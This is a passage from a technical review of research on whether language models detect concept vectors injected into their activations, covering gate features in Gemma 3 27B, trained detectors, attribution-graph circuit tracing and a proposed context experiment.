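The gate features, which support the default "No", show a similar change. The inverted V of L45 F9959, the most important gate, is clear in the instruct model but much weaker in the base model. Macar and colleagues also found no single component in the base model whose replacement affected detection. They conclude that post-training develops the gating mechanism rather than merely bringing out an existing one.

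There are two reasons to be cautious about comparing the base and instruct models. The transcoder used to read both was trained on the instruct model, so it may represent the base model's features less accurately. The base model's answers also don't depend on the injection, so it has no real detection that replacing a component could remove.

The two explanations may also be closer than they seem. In the earlier numerical example, the evidence carriers lowered the gate's activation from 10 to 2. Suppose the base model has the same carriers and connections, but the question activates its gate only to 0.2. The carriers can lower the gate by at most 0.2, so the injection hardly affects the answer. If post-training taught the model to deny such things firmly by making the question activate this gate more strongly, the model would become sensitive to injections without acquiring a new detector.

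This is a conjecture, but it fits the weak inverted V in the base model and the fact that many carriers represent ordinary topics, such as geology or astronomy. Macar and colleagues say they have not identified how post-training produces the change.

The default "No" depends partly on the role the model plays. When Macar and colleagues swapped the user and assistant roles or removed the role labels, Gemma detected fewer injections but still had no false positives. When they presented the experiment as a story, or as a dialogue between Alice and an AI called Bob, Gemma reported injections that hadn't happened. In this respect, post-training seems to have shaped the Assistant's answers more than the model's answers in general.

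A model that sometimes reports injections that did not happen can still discriminate between trials with and without one. Lindsey tested "helpful-only" versions of Claude models, which Anthropic trained with less emphasis on harmlessness and honesty. Some had many false positives, but the versions of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 reported an injection significantly more often when there was one than when there was not.

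In finished chat models, there is better evidence that the default answer of "no" hides a signal. Macar and colleagues found that refusal behavior learned in post-training suppresses reports of real injections. The logit lens results of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also support this, since a "yes" emerged inside their Qwen model even when its final answer was "no".

### A bias vector that raises detection

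Macar and colleagues also tested how much a very small change to Gemma 3 27B could improve detection. They trained a bias vector, a fixed list of numbers that they added to the output of one MLP in every trial, with or without an injected concept. They left the rest of the model unchanged.

The training data covered 400 concepts, with injections at layers 29 to 55. The target reply was a sentence naming the injected concept or, when there was no injection, denying that there was one. On 100 other concepts, a bias vector at layer 29 raised detection by 74.7 percentage points, with no false positives, and raised forced identification by 21.9 points.

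A fixed vector contains no information about whether a particular trial includes an injection, so the rest of the network has to supply it. This is the best reason to think that the vector amplifies something already there. It could do so just by pushing every answer toward "yes". Suppose the logit difference Δ is −15 without an injection and −3 with one, so the model answers "no" both times. If the vector adds 8 to both values, they become −7 and 5, and the model reports the injection without giving a false positive.

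The vector does contain a general push of this kind. Through the logit lens, "YES" becomes prominent in layers 33 to 36. The vector also improves detection when the injection is made at a later layer than the vector, and injections still work best at similar layers. Macar and colleagues conclude that the vector mainly amplifies existing components and makes the model's reports more assertive.

However, the vector may not amplify the usual route. In all 28 concepts examined, adding the vector suppressed L45 F9959 and reduced its contribution, while features and attention in layers 58 to 61 contributed more. The vector could also make previously inactive features responsive, through weights that the unmodified model has but doesn't use. For example, a feature with a threshold of 5 does not respond to an injection that gives it an input of 3. If the vector adds 4, the total input becomes 7 and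 the feature has an activation of 2. Without an injection, the feature still doesn't respond, because 4 is below the threshold.

The gain is also narrow. With the vector, Gemma recognised 16.1% of prefilled replies as not its own, down from 36.3% without it. It also became less likely to mention a hint that had changed its answer. The rate fell from 37.5% to 21.5% on one set of questions and from 44.6% to 19.4% on another. Its replies in these tests were about half as long, perhaps because the training targets were single short sentences.

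### Models trained to detect injections

Researchers can also train a model's weights directly on the task. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) did this with LoRA in seven models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used 500 concepts and injected each concept's vector at the last token of the prompt, about two thirds of the way through the network.

Before this training, the models detected at most 8.1% of injections. Afterwards, detection on 121 new concepts ranged from 43.3% in Llama 3 8B to 95.5% in Qwen 2.5 32B, which also named 71.2% of the concepts. None of the models had a false positive in the main test, which had only 125 trials without injection. In a separate test of different token positions, Gemma 2 9B had false positives in 4% to 6% of trials.

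Rivera and Africa explain why such a detector should be easy to learn. Treat the ordinary variation of the residual stream between prompts as a bell curve in many dimensions, with Σ describing its spread in each direction. For a known vector v and an injection strength α, the best possible detector is linear, once the expected state for the prompt has been subtracted, and its success depends on

signal-to-noise ratio = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

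In one dimension, this is the size of the injection divided by the standard deviation of ordinary variation. If an injection at strength 1 shifts the state by 1.5 standard deviations, a detector with a 1% false positive rate catches about 20% of injections. At strength 2, the shift is 3 standard deviations and the detector catches about 75%. Gemma 2 9B's detection rate rises similarly steeply, from 0% at strength 0.5 to 56% at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2.

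Whether a trained model detects an injected vector depends strongly on the vector's direction. Rivera and Africa made vectors for the same concepts with ten methods and scaled them to the same average length. Gemma 2 9B detected 64% to 96% of the vectors whose cosine similarity to the training vectors was about 0.7 or more, but at most 9% of those below 0.3. They conclude that the model learned to recognise a family of directions, not anomalies in general. However, one eighth of the training examples on this task contained random vectors and had "nothing was injected" as the correct answer, so the training explicitly taught the model to ignore one kind of anomaly.

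### Rotation toward a shared direction

Rivera and Africa compared runs of Gemma 2 9B with and without an injection to see what happens between the injection and the report. At each layer, they subtracted one residual stream from the other, leaving only the change the injection caused. They averaged the changes at the last layer over many concepts and called the direction of this average the detection direction.

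At the injection layer, the changes for 18 new concepts had a cosine similarity to this direction of about 0.2 (an angle of about 78°). The similarity rose gradually across layers, reaching about 0.75 (about 41°) by the last one.

For example, suppose the residual stream has three dimensions and the detection direction is (0, 0, 1). Injecting "bread" changes the residual stream by (5, 0, 1), and injecting "justice" changes it by (0, 5, 1). These changes are almost at right angles to each other, and each is 79° from the detection direction. Later layers respond by adding (−2, 0, 2.4) for "bread" and (0, −2, 2.4) for "justice". The changes are now (3, 0, 3.4) and (0, 3, 3.4), each 41° from the detection direction and only 56° apart. The layers turn the changes toward the detection direction only in the sense that they add outputs that weaken the parts specific to each concept and strengthen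 the part the concepts share.

Rivera and Africa found that a single affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) could predict the change at the last layer from the injected vector. For new concepts, the predicted and actual changes had a cosine similarity of 0.85. When they added the predicted change at the last layer, the probability of a detection report was 0.503, almost the same as with a real injection. When they added the original concept vector there instead, the probability was 0.326, slightly lower than with no injection.

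The rotation is limited evidence about the mechanism. The last layer determines the next word, and the model has learned to begin its reports similarly for all concepts, so the changes have to become similar by that layer. For "anger", the predicted change raises the logit for "Yes" by about 96 and lowers the logit for "No" by about 156. The detection direction may therefore largely represent the answer, whatever computation produced it.

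Rivera and Africa also report a puzzlingly low similarity, only 0.31, for a constant prediction that is the same for every concept. The best constant should be close to the average change, which defines the detection direction, and the new concepts had a similarity of about 0.75 to that direction. If 0.75 is the right baseline, the affine map adds much less than the comparison with 0.31 suggests.

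Attention's role in the process is spread across many layers. Removing the five most important heads in any one layer changed detection by less than 3%. As Rivera and Africa held attention outputs at their normal values in more layers, reports of "anger" became steadily less likely, but their likelihood approached the level without injection only when the researchers included every layer after the injection.

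### From trained detectors to untrained ones

Macar and colleagues see the rotation as consistent with their circuit, in which many carriers act on a few gates. In both findings, different concepts lead to a common signal. But any model that answers "yes" to many different injections must combine them somewhere, so this similarity is weak evidence that the mechanisms are the same.

Rivera and Africa argue that finetuning redirects a computation the model already had. An affine map predicts the effect of an injection almost as well without the LoRA weights as with them, with a cosine similarity of 0.79 without them. However, the change it predicts without them does not trigger a report in the finetuned model. The map's accuracy shows that the original layers transform injected vectors in a fairly regular way, but many networks would do the same for moderate changes to their input, whether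 or not they could detect an injection.

The speed of learning is also weak evidence that the network had a detector before training. Detection on concepts kept for validation rose from 0% to 70% in the first pass through the training data. That would be expected if the network already had a detector, but also if it had only a trace of the vector that the new weights learned to read.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel exclude finetuned models from *Can LLMs Introspect?* because finetuning may install a mechanism for the task instead of revealing a general capacity. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* gives some support to this concern. Its models learned to report low-level signals, such as the activity of individual neurons, and could do so at new token positions but not for neurons or layers absent from training.

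Finetuning also lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on school mathematics problems from 82.8% to 13.0%. Learning to detect injections evidently did not help the model resist them. When Rivera and Africa injected vectors that favoured a wrong answer to a factual question, the finetuned model gave that answer in 39.6% of trials, compared with 14.1% before finetuning. Part of the difference may arise because the original models more often produced garbled text at high injection strengths, which cannot count as the wrong answer.

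OLMo's preference training is more informative about how detection arises without special training, because it never rewarded the model for reporting an injection. The ability must therefore have come from weight changes that served other purposes.

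## Testing the explanations by circuit tracing in open models

Researchers still don't know whether the gate features in Gemma 3 27B compare activations with an expectation, or whether the gate heads in smaller models act through similar features. Both questions are about the kind of causal links between components that circuit tracing looks for.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows which features led a model to produce one token on one prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built such graphs for an 18-layer test model and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

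Researchers start by training a transcoder whose features each read the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a model that people can inspect, but it only roughly imitates the original. For the 18-layer model, the replacement built with the largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts.

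They therefore make a corrected copy for each prompt. At every layer and position, they add an error term equal to what the features fail to reproduce. They also freeze the attention weights and the factors that rescale the residual stream at their values from the original run. The corrected copy then gives exactly the original output on that one prompt.

Freezing these parts makes the influence of one feature on another linear:

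edge = activation of the source feature × weight from source to target

Each edge is the source's activation times a weight, which measures how well the source's output matches the target's input weights, over all paths through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. For example, suppose a feature that represents the question has an activation of 6 and a weight of 1 to a gate feature, and an evidence carrier has an activation of 3 and a weight of −1 to the same gate. Their edges are 6 and −3. If an error term adds 1, the gate's total input is 4.

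The nodes of the graph are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely output tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. Their default setting removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

The graph describes the corrected copy, which may work differently from the original model. To check the graph, Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the original and looked at whether other features responded as predicted. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect measured when the first feature was ablated. Predictions were fairly good one layer after a change but became much worse over many layers. This matters for Gemma because its most important gate feature is eight layers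 after the usual injection layer.

### What an injection changes

In an ordinary graph, every influence begins at an input token or an error term. An injected vector is neither, so the graph needs another node for it. The weight of the edge from this node to a feature is the injection strength multiplied by the match between the concept vector and the feature's input weights, again summed over all paths.

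An injection can change the edges from the text even though the text stays the same. In the earlier rescaling example, an injection lengthened the residual stream and so reduced a gate's input from 0.5 to 0.35. In the graph of the injected run, the edge from the text to the gate is 0.35. The edge from the injection to the gate is 0 because the injected vector has no component along the gate's input direction, so the graph doesn't show that the injection caused the whole drop.

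Another problem is that the graph contains only active features, so a gate that an injection switches off completely is missing from it. Ameisen and colleagues encountered this with features that push Claude to say it can't answer a question. Features for familiar people and facts suppress these, much as evidence carriers suppress gates in Gemma. The researchers found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about a known person and an invented one, and looking at features active in either. For injections, the natural comparison is between runs with and without the vector.

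In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues use steering attribution to divide the effect of injection strength among features. With A for a feature's activation, s for a strength that rises from 0 to the chosen value α, and Δ again for the logit difference between "Yes" and "No", a feature's share is:

share = (1 / total change in Δ) × ∫₀^α (∂Δ/∂A)(∂A/∂s) ds

The derivative ∂A/∂s measures how strongly the feature responds to the injection, and ∂Δ/∂A measures how strongly the answer responds to the feature. A feature matters only if it responds to the injection and also affects the answer. For instance, the features that responded most to the researchers' trained bias vector were for function words and punctuation, although the vector's clearest effect on the output was to promote "YES".

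In the earlier numerical example, a carrier's activation equals the injection strength, the gate's activation is 10 minus twice the carrier's, and Δ is 5 minus the gate's. The gate falls by 2 for each unit of strength, and Δ rises by 1 for each unit the gate falls. Multiplying these rates shows that Δ rises by 2 through the gate for each unit of strength. At a strength of 4, this adds up to 8, the total change in Δ from −5 to 3, so the gate's share is 1. The carrier's share is also 1, because the whole effect passes through it at an earlier layer. Shares within a layer add up to 1 if the calculation includes what the features miss, but adding shares across layers would count the same effect twice.

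The integral is needed because a feature's activation can reach zero. At a strength of 6, the gate in this example is off and no longer responds to small changes, so the derivatives at that strength alone would give it a share of 0. Integrating over strengths from 0 to 6 gives the correct share of 1.

Steering attribution differentiates through the model's nonlinear steps, including the one that turns attention scores into weights, instead of freezing them. It can therefore include the effects of shifts in attention, and would include those of rescaling in the same way, but it doesn't separate their contributions. It also adds up the effects of many small changes, and that sum may differ from the effect of removing a feature altogether, so ablation is still necessary.

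The amount of computation does not depend on the number of features. Evaluating one strength takes about as much computation as four forward passes (runs of the model on a prompt), so evaluating 20 strengths takes about 80 passes. Tracing the edges takes more computation, and Macar and colleagues do it only for the most important nodes.

### Weaknesses of the tools

Researchers train transcoders on ordinary text, but an injection can produce activations that no text produces, so transcoders may explain them poorly. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware disguised by scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused. Gemma's public transcoders may do worse than Claude's because each covers only one layer. In one pair of graphs for the same prompt, single-layer transcoders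 scored 0.37 on a measure of how completely features explain the output, compared with 0.61 for cross-layer ones.

Researchers can measure how poorly the transcoder's features capture an injection's effects by comparing the size of the error terms with and without the injection. They can also copy only the error terms from an injected run into a clean one. If the model then reports an injection, the features have missed part of the mechanism. Training the transcoder on injected activations as well as ordinary ones should reduce the errors, but the transcoder might also learn injection features that match nothing the model uses.

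Because attention is frozen, the graph does not show why a head attends to a position. When Claude answers a multiple-choice question with "B", for example, the graph traces the answer to the "B" in the list but does not show how the model determined that option was right. A graph for the localization task would likewise connect the answer "6" to the token after candidate 6 without showing why the router heads attended there.

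Kamath and colleagues developed a partial remedy. If the query and the key are both sums of features, the attention score is a sum of products between pairs of features, one from the query and one from the key. In the multiple-choice example, they found that heads attend to a feature that marks the correct answer, and that moving this feature to another option changed the model's answer. For an injection, the concept vector could be treated as a separate part of the key, and its products with the query's features would show which of those features make a head attend to it.

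The method needs sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, and the resulting graphs no longer treat the MLPs as linear. It also explains each position's attention score separately, although the attention a position receives depends on the other positions' scores too. Zou and colleagues avoid autoencoders by splitting each change in score into a part from the altered key and a part from the altered query, but this doesn't identify the features involved.

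Attention heads can also compensate for each other. Kamath and colleagues had to alter 3% to 10% of heads to stop Claude from repeating a name used earlier in the text. When they held the other heads' attention weights fixed, altering fewer than half as many heads was enough. Researchers could check whether such compensation hides a role for attention in Gemma by holding the other layers' attention weights fixed while they remove one layer.

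There are so many evidence carriers that the effect of a small group may be too small to measure. Restoring all 441,000 lowered detection by 24.8 percentage points. If they contributed equally, 1,000 carriers would account for about 0.06 points of that drop. With 1,000 trials, the standard error of a detection rate near 39% is about 1.5 points, so an experiment of that size could not reveal the effect of 1,000 carriers or fewer.

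Measuring the gate's activation or Δ instead of counting reports helps a good deal, because one forward pass gives an exact value. Researchers can also remove the injection's total contribution to the gate's input instead of testing each carrier separately. This would show how much the gate matters in a real injection, but not which carriers lower its activation.

Researchers could look for components that work only in combination by adapting the search that Zou and colleagues used for attention heads. The search gives each head an adjustable score, patches a fixed number of the highest-scoring heads, and then adjusts all the scores according to the effect on the answer. The chosen groups clearly outperformed random groups only once they contained between 16 and 32 heads, and testing heads one at a time can miss such a group. But there may be no small group to find if hundreds of thousands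 of carriers provide overlapping information.

### What each explanation predicts

The table lists five tests and the result each explanation predicts for them. It separates two kinds of anomaly detector, one with a fixed baseline and one that compares activations with those the conversation makes likely.

| Test | General push toward "yes" | Fixed baseline | Comparison with context | Attention to altered positions | Narrow circuits |
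|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inject a concept where the conversation makes it expected, and where it does not | Same shift in both conversations and on control questions | False reports from the text alone where the concept is expected | No false reports from the text, and possibly fewer reports of the injection | Fewer reports where the concept is expected, if heads compare positions | Context matters in some tasks only |
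| Block attention to positions before the injection | Shift remains | Reports remain | Effect of the conversation disappears | Reports remain, but fall if attention to the altered positions is blocked | Some tasks suffer and others do not |
| Patch gate features and gate heads from one task into another | All yes-or-no answers shift, but not choices of position | Reports transfer if the tasks share the detector | Reports transfer if the tasks share the detector | Gate heads transfer between tasks with an injection before the answer | Little transfer, except where the answers have the same form |
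| Inject at one position, then at all | Shift grows with the number of positions | Reports become more frequent | Reports may fall, because the expectation changes too | More frequent reports, but location becomes guesswork | Different components matter in each case |
| Inject random directions of the same length | About as many reports as with concepts | Few reports | Few reports | Few reports, if heads read only some directions | Results differ between tasks |

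Several explanations could be true at once. For example, a fixed-baseline detector could receive its input through attention and still serve only one task. The tests are therefore more useful for ruling out an explanation in a given model and task than for identifying a single correct one.

Lindsey has already injected random directions, as have Zou and colleagues, with few or no correct reports. Zou and colleagues selected the best concepts but not the best random directions. This hardly matters in Gemma 3 12B, where they tried 600 random directions in 300 trials each and no trial was correct, so selecting the best directions would not have helped. In LLaMA, some trials were correct, so a few directions could have worked well despite the low average. A fairer test would also include random mixtures of concept vectors. These lie in the space that concepts occupy but do not represent any single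 concept, so a detector that covers that space should report them.

Injecting at one position and then at all ten separates the effect of altered content from the effect of shifted attention. Suppose a head attends equally to ten positions, and an injection raises a position's attention score by 2. With one altered position, that position receives 45% of the attention. With five, the altered positions together receive 88%, and with ten they receive all of it. The head therefore copies more altered content as more positions are altered. But when all ten are altered, each again receives 10%, so the attention weights no longer indicate a location. Zou and colleagues found that altered content contributes much more than shifted attention in two of their three models. If this also holds for several injections, those models should report an injection more often but name an arbitrary position.

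Patching between tasks requires some care, because a head's output also contains information about the prompt it came from. To avoid transferring this, researchers could add only the change that the injection caused:

patched output in task B = clean output in B + (injected output in A − clean output in A)

Task A could be localization, and task B the question about injected thoughts. If the gate heads act through the gate features, this patch should lower the gate features' activations in task B and raise Δ. If Δ rises but those activations do not change, the heads affect the answer in some other way. Patching random heads from the same layers would serve as a control.

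Blocking attention to everything before the injection would remove the explanation of the experiment, and the model might then not understand the question. Researchers should block only the part of the conversation that makes the concept expected. They should also leave the marker at the start of the text available, because the last position attends to it heavily when nothing is injected. Blocking attention only in the layers after the injection may not be enough, because earlier layers may already have copied an expectation to later positions.

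### Bread in a conversation about baking

The clearest way to tell a fixed baseline from a comparison with context is to vary the topic of the conversation. Gemma 3 27B is the natural choice because researchers already know its most important gate feature, L45 F9959. The test could use 80 concepts that the model detects in 20% to 80% of trials at the usual layer and strength. Their detection rates could then rise or fall, unlike rates already at 0% or 100%.

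The researchers would arrange the concepts in 40 pairs, such as bread and granite, and write two short conversations for each pair, in this example one about baking and one about quarrying. After each conversation, they would give the usual explanation of the experiment. They would start the injection just before the question, so the conversation would keep its normal activations. They would inject each concept's vector into both conversations, so each concept would be expected in one and unexpected in the other.

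With S for the change in Δ that an injection causes, the effect of context is:

C = ½ [S(bread, quarrying) + S(granite, baking) − S(bread, baking) − S(granite, quarrying)]

If a vector is generally easy to detect, or a conversation generally makes the model more suspicious, that effect cancels out of C. A push that adds 4 in every condition gives C = 0. If an unexpected injection adds 4 and an expected one adds 1, C is 3.

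However, a positive C would not prove that the detector's baseline depends on context. Even with a fixed baseline, S would be small in the baking conversation if talk of baking had already lowered the gate almost to zero, because injecting bread could lower it only a little further. The model might also detect the bread equally well in both conversations but attribute it to the talk of baking, in which case the context would affect the answer only after detection.

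The peak of the gate's inverted V can help show whether the gate compares bread with a fixed baseline or with an expected amount. Researchers would measure the gate's activation at injection strengths from −6 to 6 and find the midpoint of the peak. Suppose the baking conversation alone adds as much bread to the residual stream as an injection at a strength of 1. A gate with a fixed baseline would treat this as a deviation, so its peak would move to −1, where the injection cancels the added bread. A gate that uses an expected amount would peak at the strength where the amount of bread matches it.

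| | Peak in an unrelated conversation | Peak in the baking conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 0 | −1 |
| Comparison, model expects the amount present | 0 | 0 |
| Comparison, model expects twice that amount | 0 | +1 |
| Response to any disturbance | 0 | 0 |

The conversation may also make the model more or less inclined to say "No", but this would mainly change the peak's height, not its position.

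Researchers would have to check that each conversation has the intended effect. They could measure how much of the concept is in the residual stream by projecting the activations onto the concept's vector, and measure expectation by the probability the model assigns to a sentence that mentions the concept. Half of the conversations should imply the concept without naming it, to separate the effect of expecting the concept from the effect of having just read its name.

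The main outcomes would be Δ, the gate's activation, and the share of replies that report an injection. Whether the model correctly names the injected concept would be a poor measure, since it could guess "bread" from the conversation. Instead of having a judge grade every reply, researchers could estimate the share of reports as Macar and colleagues did in some of their tests. They weighted the probability of each possible first token by how often replies that began with it reported an injection. Those weights might differ between kinds of conversation, so researchers would need to estimate them again for each kind.

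Several controls are necessary:

- Both conversations without an injection, to measure false reports caused by the text.
- A concept that fits neither conversation, to see whether one of them makes the model generally more sensitive.
- An equally strange question with the same expected answer, such as Lederman and Mahowald's question about Donald Trump and a cow.
- Random directions and random mixtures of concepts, scaled to the length of the concept vectors.
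- Concept vectors taken from passages that mention the concept only in passing, because the usual vectors may include an expectation of talking about it.
- Trial numbers from 1 to 10, since some higher numbers cause false reports.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel's trials with manipulated text resemble the first of these controls, but their text also included an instruction to talk about the concept.

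The explanation that injection generally pushes the model toward "yes" would be wrong if the injection moved Δ on the detection question but not on the equally strange one. The fixed-baseline explanation would be wrong if the baking conversation clearly added bread to the residual stream but the gate's peak stayed at 0 or moved to positive strengths, with no false reports. The context-comparison explanation would be wrong if the peak moved to negative strengths by the amount of bread that the text added, because the gate would then be treating ordinary talk about bread as a deviation.

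Researchers need an additional run to test the role of attention. The injection in this design covers the answer position, so they can hold all attention outputs there at their clean values and check whether the model still reports the injection. If its reports don't change, detection in this setting does not depend on reading altered states from other positions. This design alone can't refute the narrow-circuit explanation. To do that, researchers would have to find the same effect of context in the same features and heads on other tasks, such as localization and the question about prefilled replies.

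A sample of 40 pairs should be large enough to detect moderate effects. If the difference in detection rates between expected and unexpected injections had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across pairs, the standard error of the mean difference would be about 3 points. Measuring Δ and the gate would take 41,600 forward passes (80 concepts × 2 conversations × 13 strengths × 10 trial numbers × 2 questions). The researchers would also need 100 replies for each concept in each conversation, or 16,000 in total, about a third of the 50,000 that Macar and colleagues generated to measure their basic detection rates.

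### Available models and tools

Almost everything needed to trace circuits in Gemma 3 27B is public. Gemma Scope 2 provides transcoders and sparse autoencoders, and Macar and colleagues have released their code, their list of 500 concepts, and a version of the model without the direction that mediates refusal. At a strength of 2, this version detected 63.8% of injections, compared with 10.8% for the original, though false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. Its main gate feature still shows the inverted V, so researchers could use this version to study weaker injections.

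Zou and colleagues have released their code and data splits for Qwen3-4B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Their work on attention heads needs no transcoders, so other researchers could repeat it in any open model that can do the task. Applying their search to Gemma 3 27B would let researchers study gate heads and gate features in the same model.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a library for computing attribution graphs on popular open-weight models. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme developed it with Decode Research. The library works on models that already have transcoders, and it lets users set features to chosen values. Users can explore the graphs on the website Neuronpedia, which also presents replications and extensions of the method by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. To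 study injections with these tools, researchers still need to add a node for the injected vector and compare the results with the clean run.

A university group could obtain the hardware needed for this tracing. Zou and colleagues ran all their experiments on one machine with eight 48-gigabyte NVIDIA A40 GPUs, or 384 gigabytes of GPU memory in total. At two bytes per parameter, Gemma 3 27B takes up about 54 gigabytes. The 24 transcoders for the layers after the injection would add about 135 gigabytes, bringing the total to about half of the machine's GPU memory. Calculating gradients takes more memory, but researchers can reduce the amount needed by loading the transcoders a few at a time.

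### From open models to closed ones

A circuit that detects injections in an open model shows that a transformer trained for other purposes can contain such a mechanism. If changing the circuit's components makes the model report an injection when there was none, those components can be sufficient for a report. In Gemma 3 27B, changing the gates had this effect in at most about a quarter of trials without an injection. Neither finding shows that Claude contains the same circuit.

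Results from open models can still weaken an argument about Claude. If carriers for ordinary topics and a default "No" are enough to produce some accurate reports, then accurate reports alone do not show that a model represents its own states as such. The claim that Claude does so needs further evidence, such as a circuit in Claude that does something Gemma's circuit does not.

Zou and colleagues found gate heads and router heads in three models from different families, which makes it more plausible that other models have them too. But three is a small sample. Even if the researchers had picked the models at random, finding the heads in all three would only rule out, at 95% confidence, that fewer than about 37% of all models have them. The researchers did not pick the models at random, and none of the three has more than 12 billion parameters. They also searched each model for a fixed number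 of heads, using the same method and task, so the similarity between the models is partly a result of the method.

The circuit of carriers and gates has much less support, because Macar and colleagues traced it in only one model, which has 27 billion parameters. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemma differ in which concepts they detect best, and other developers' preference training may produce a different default answer or none at all. Similar detection rates in two models are weak evidence that they share a circuit, since several mechanisms could produce the same rate.

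Anthropic could run these tests on Claude. Ameisen and colleagues have already trained a 30-million-feature transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, although Lindsey's best results came from Opus 4.1. Much of the baking experiment doesn't need a transcoder. Injecting concepts in the two conversations and measuring Δ would show whether context changes Claude's reports. If talk of baking alone caused false reports, that would suggest a fixed baseline.
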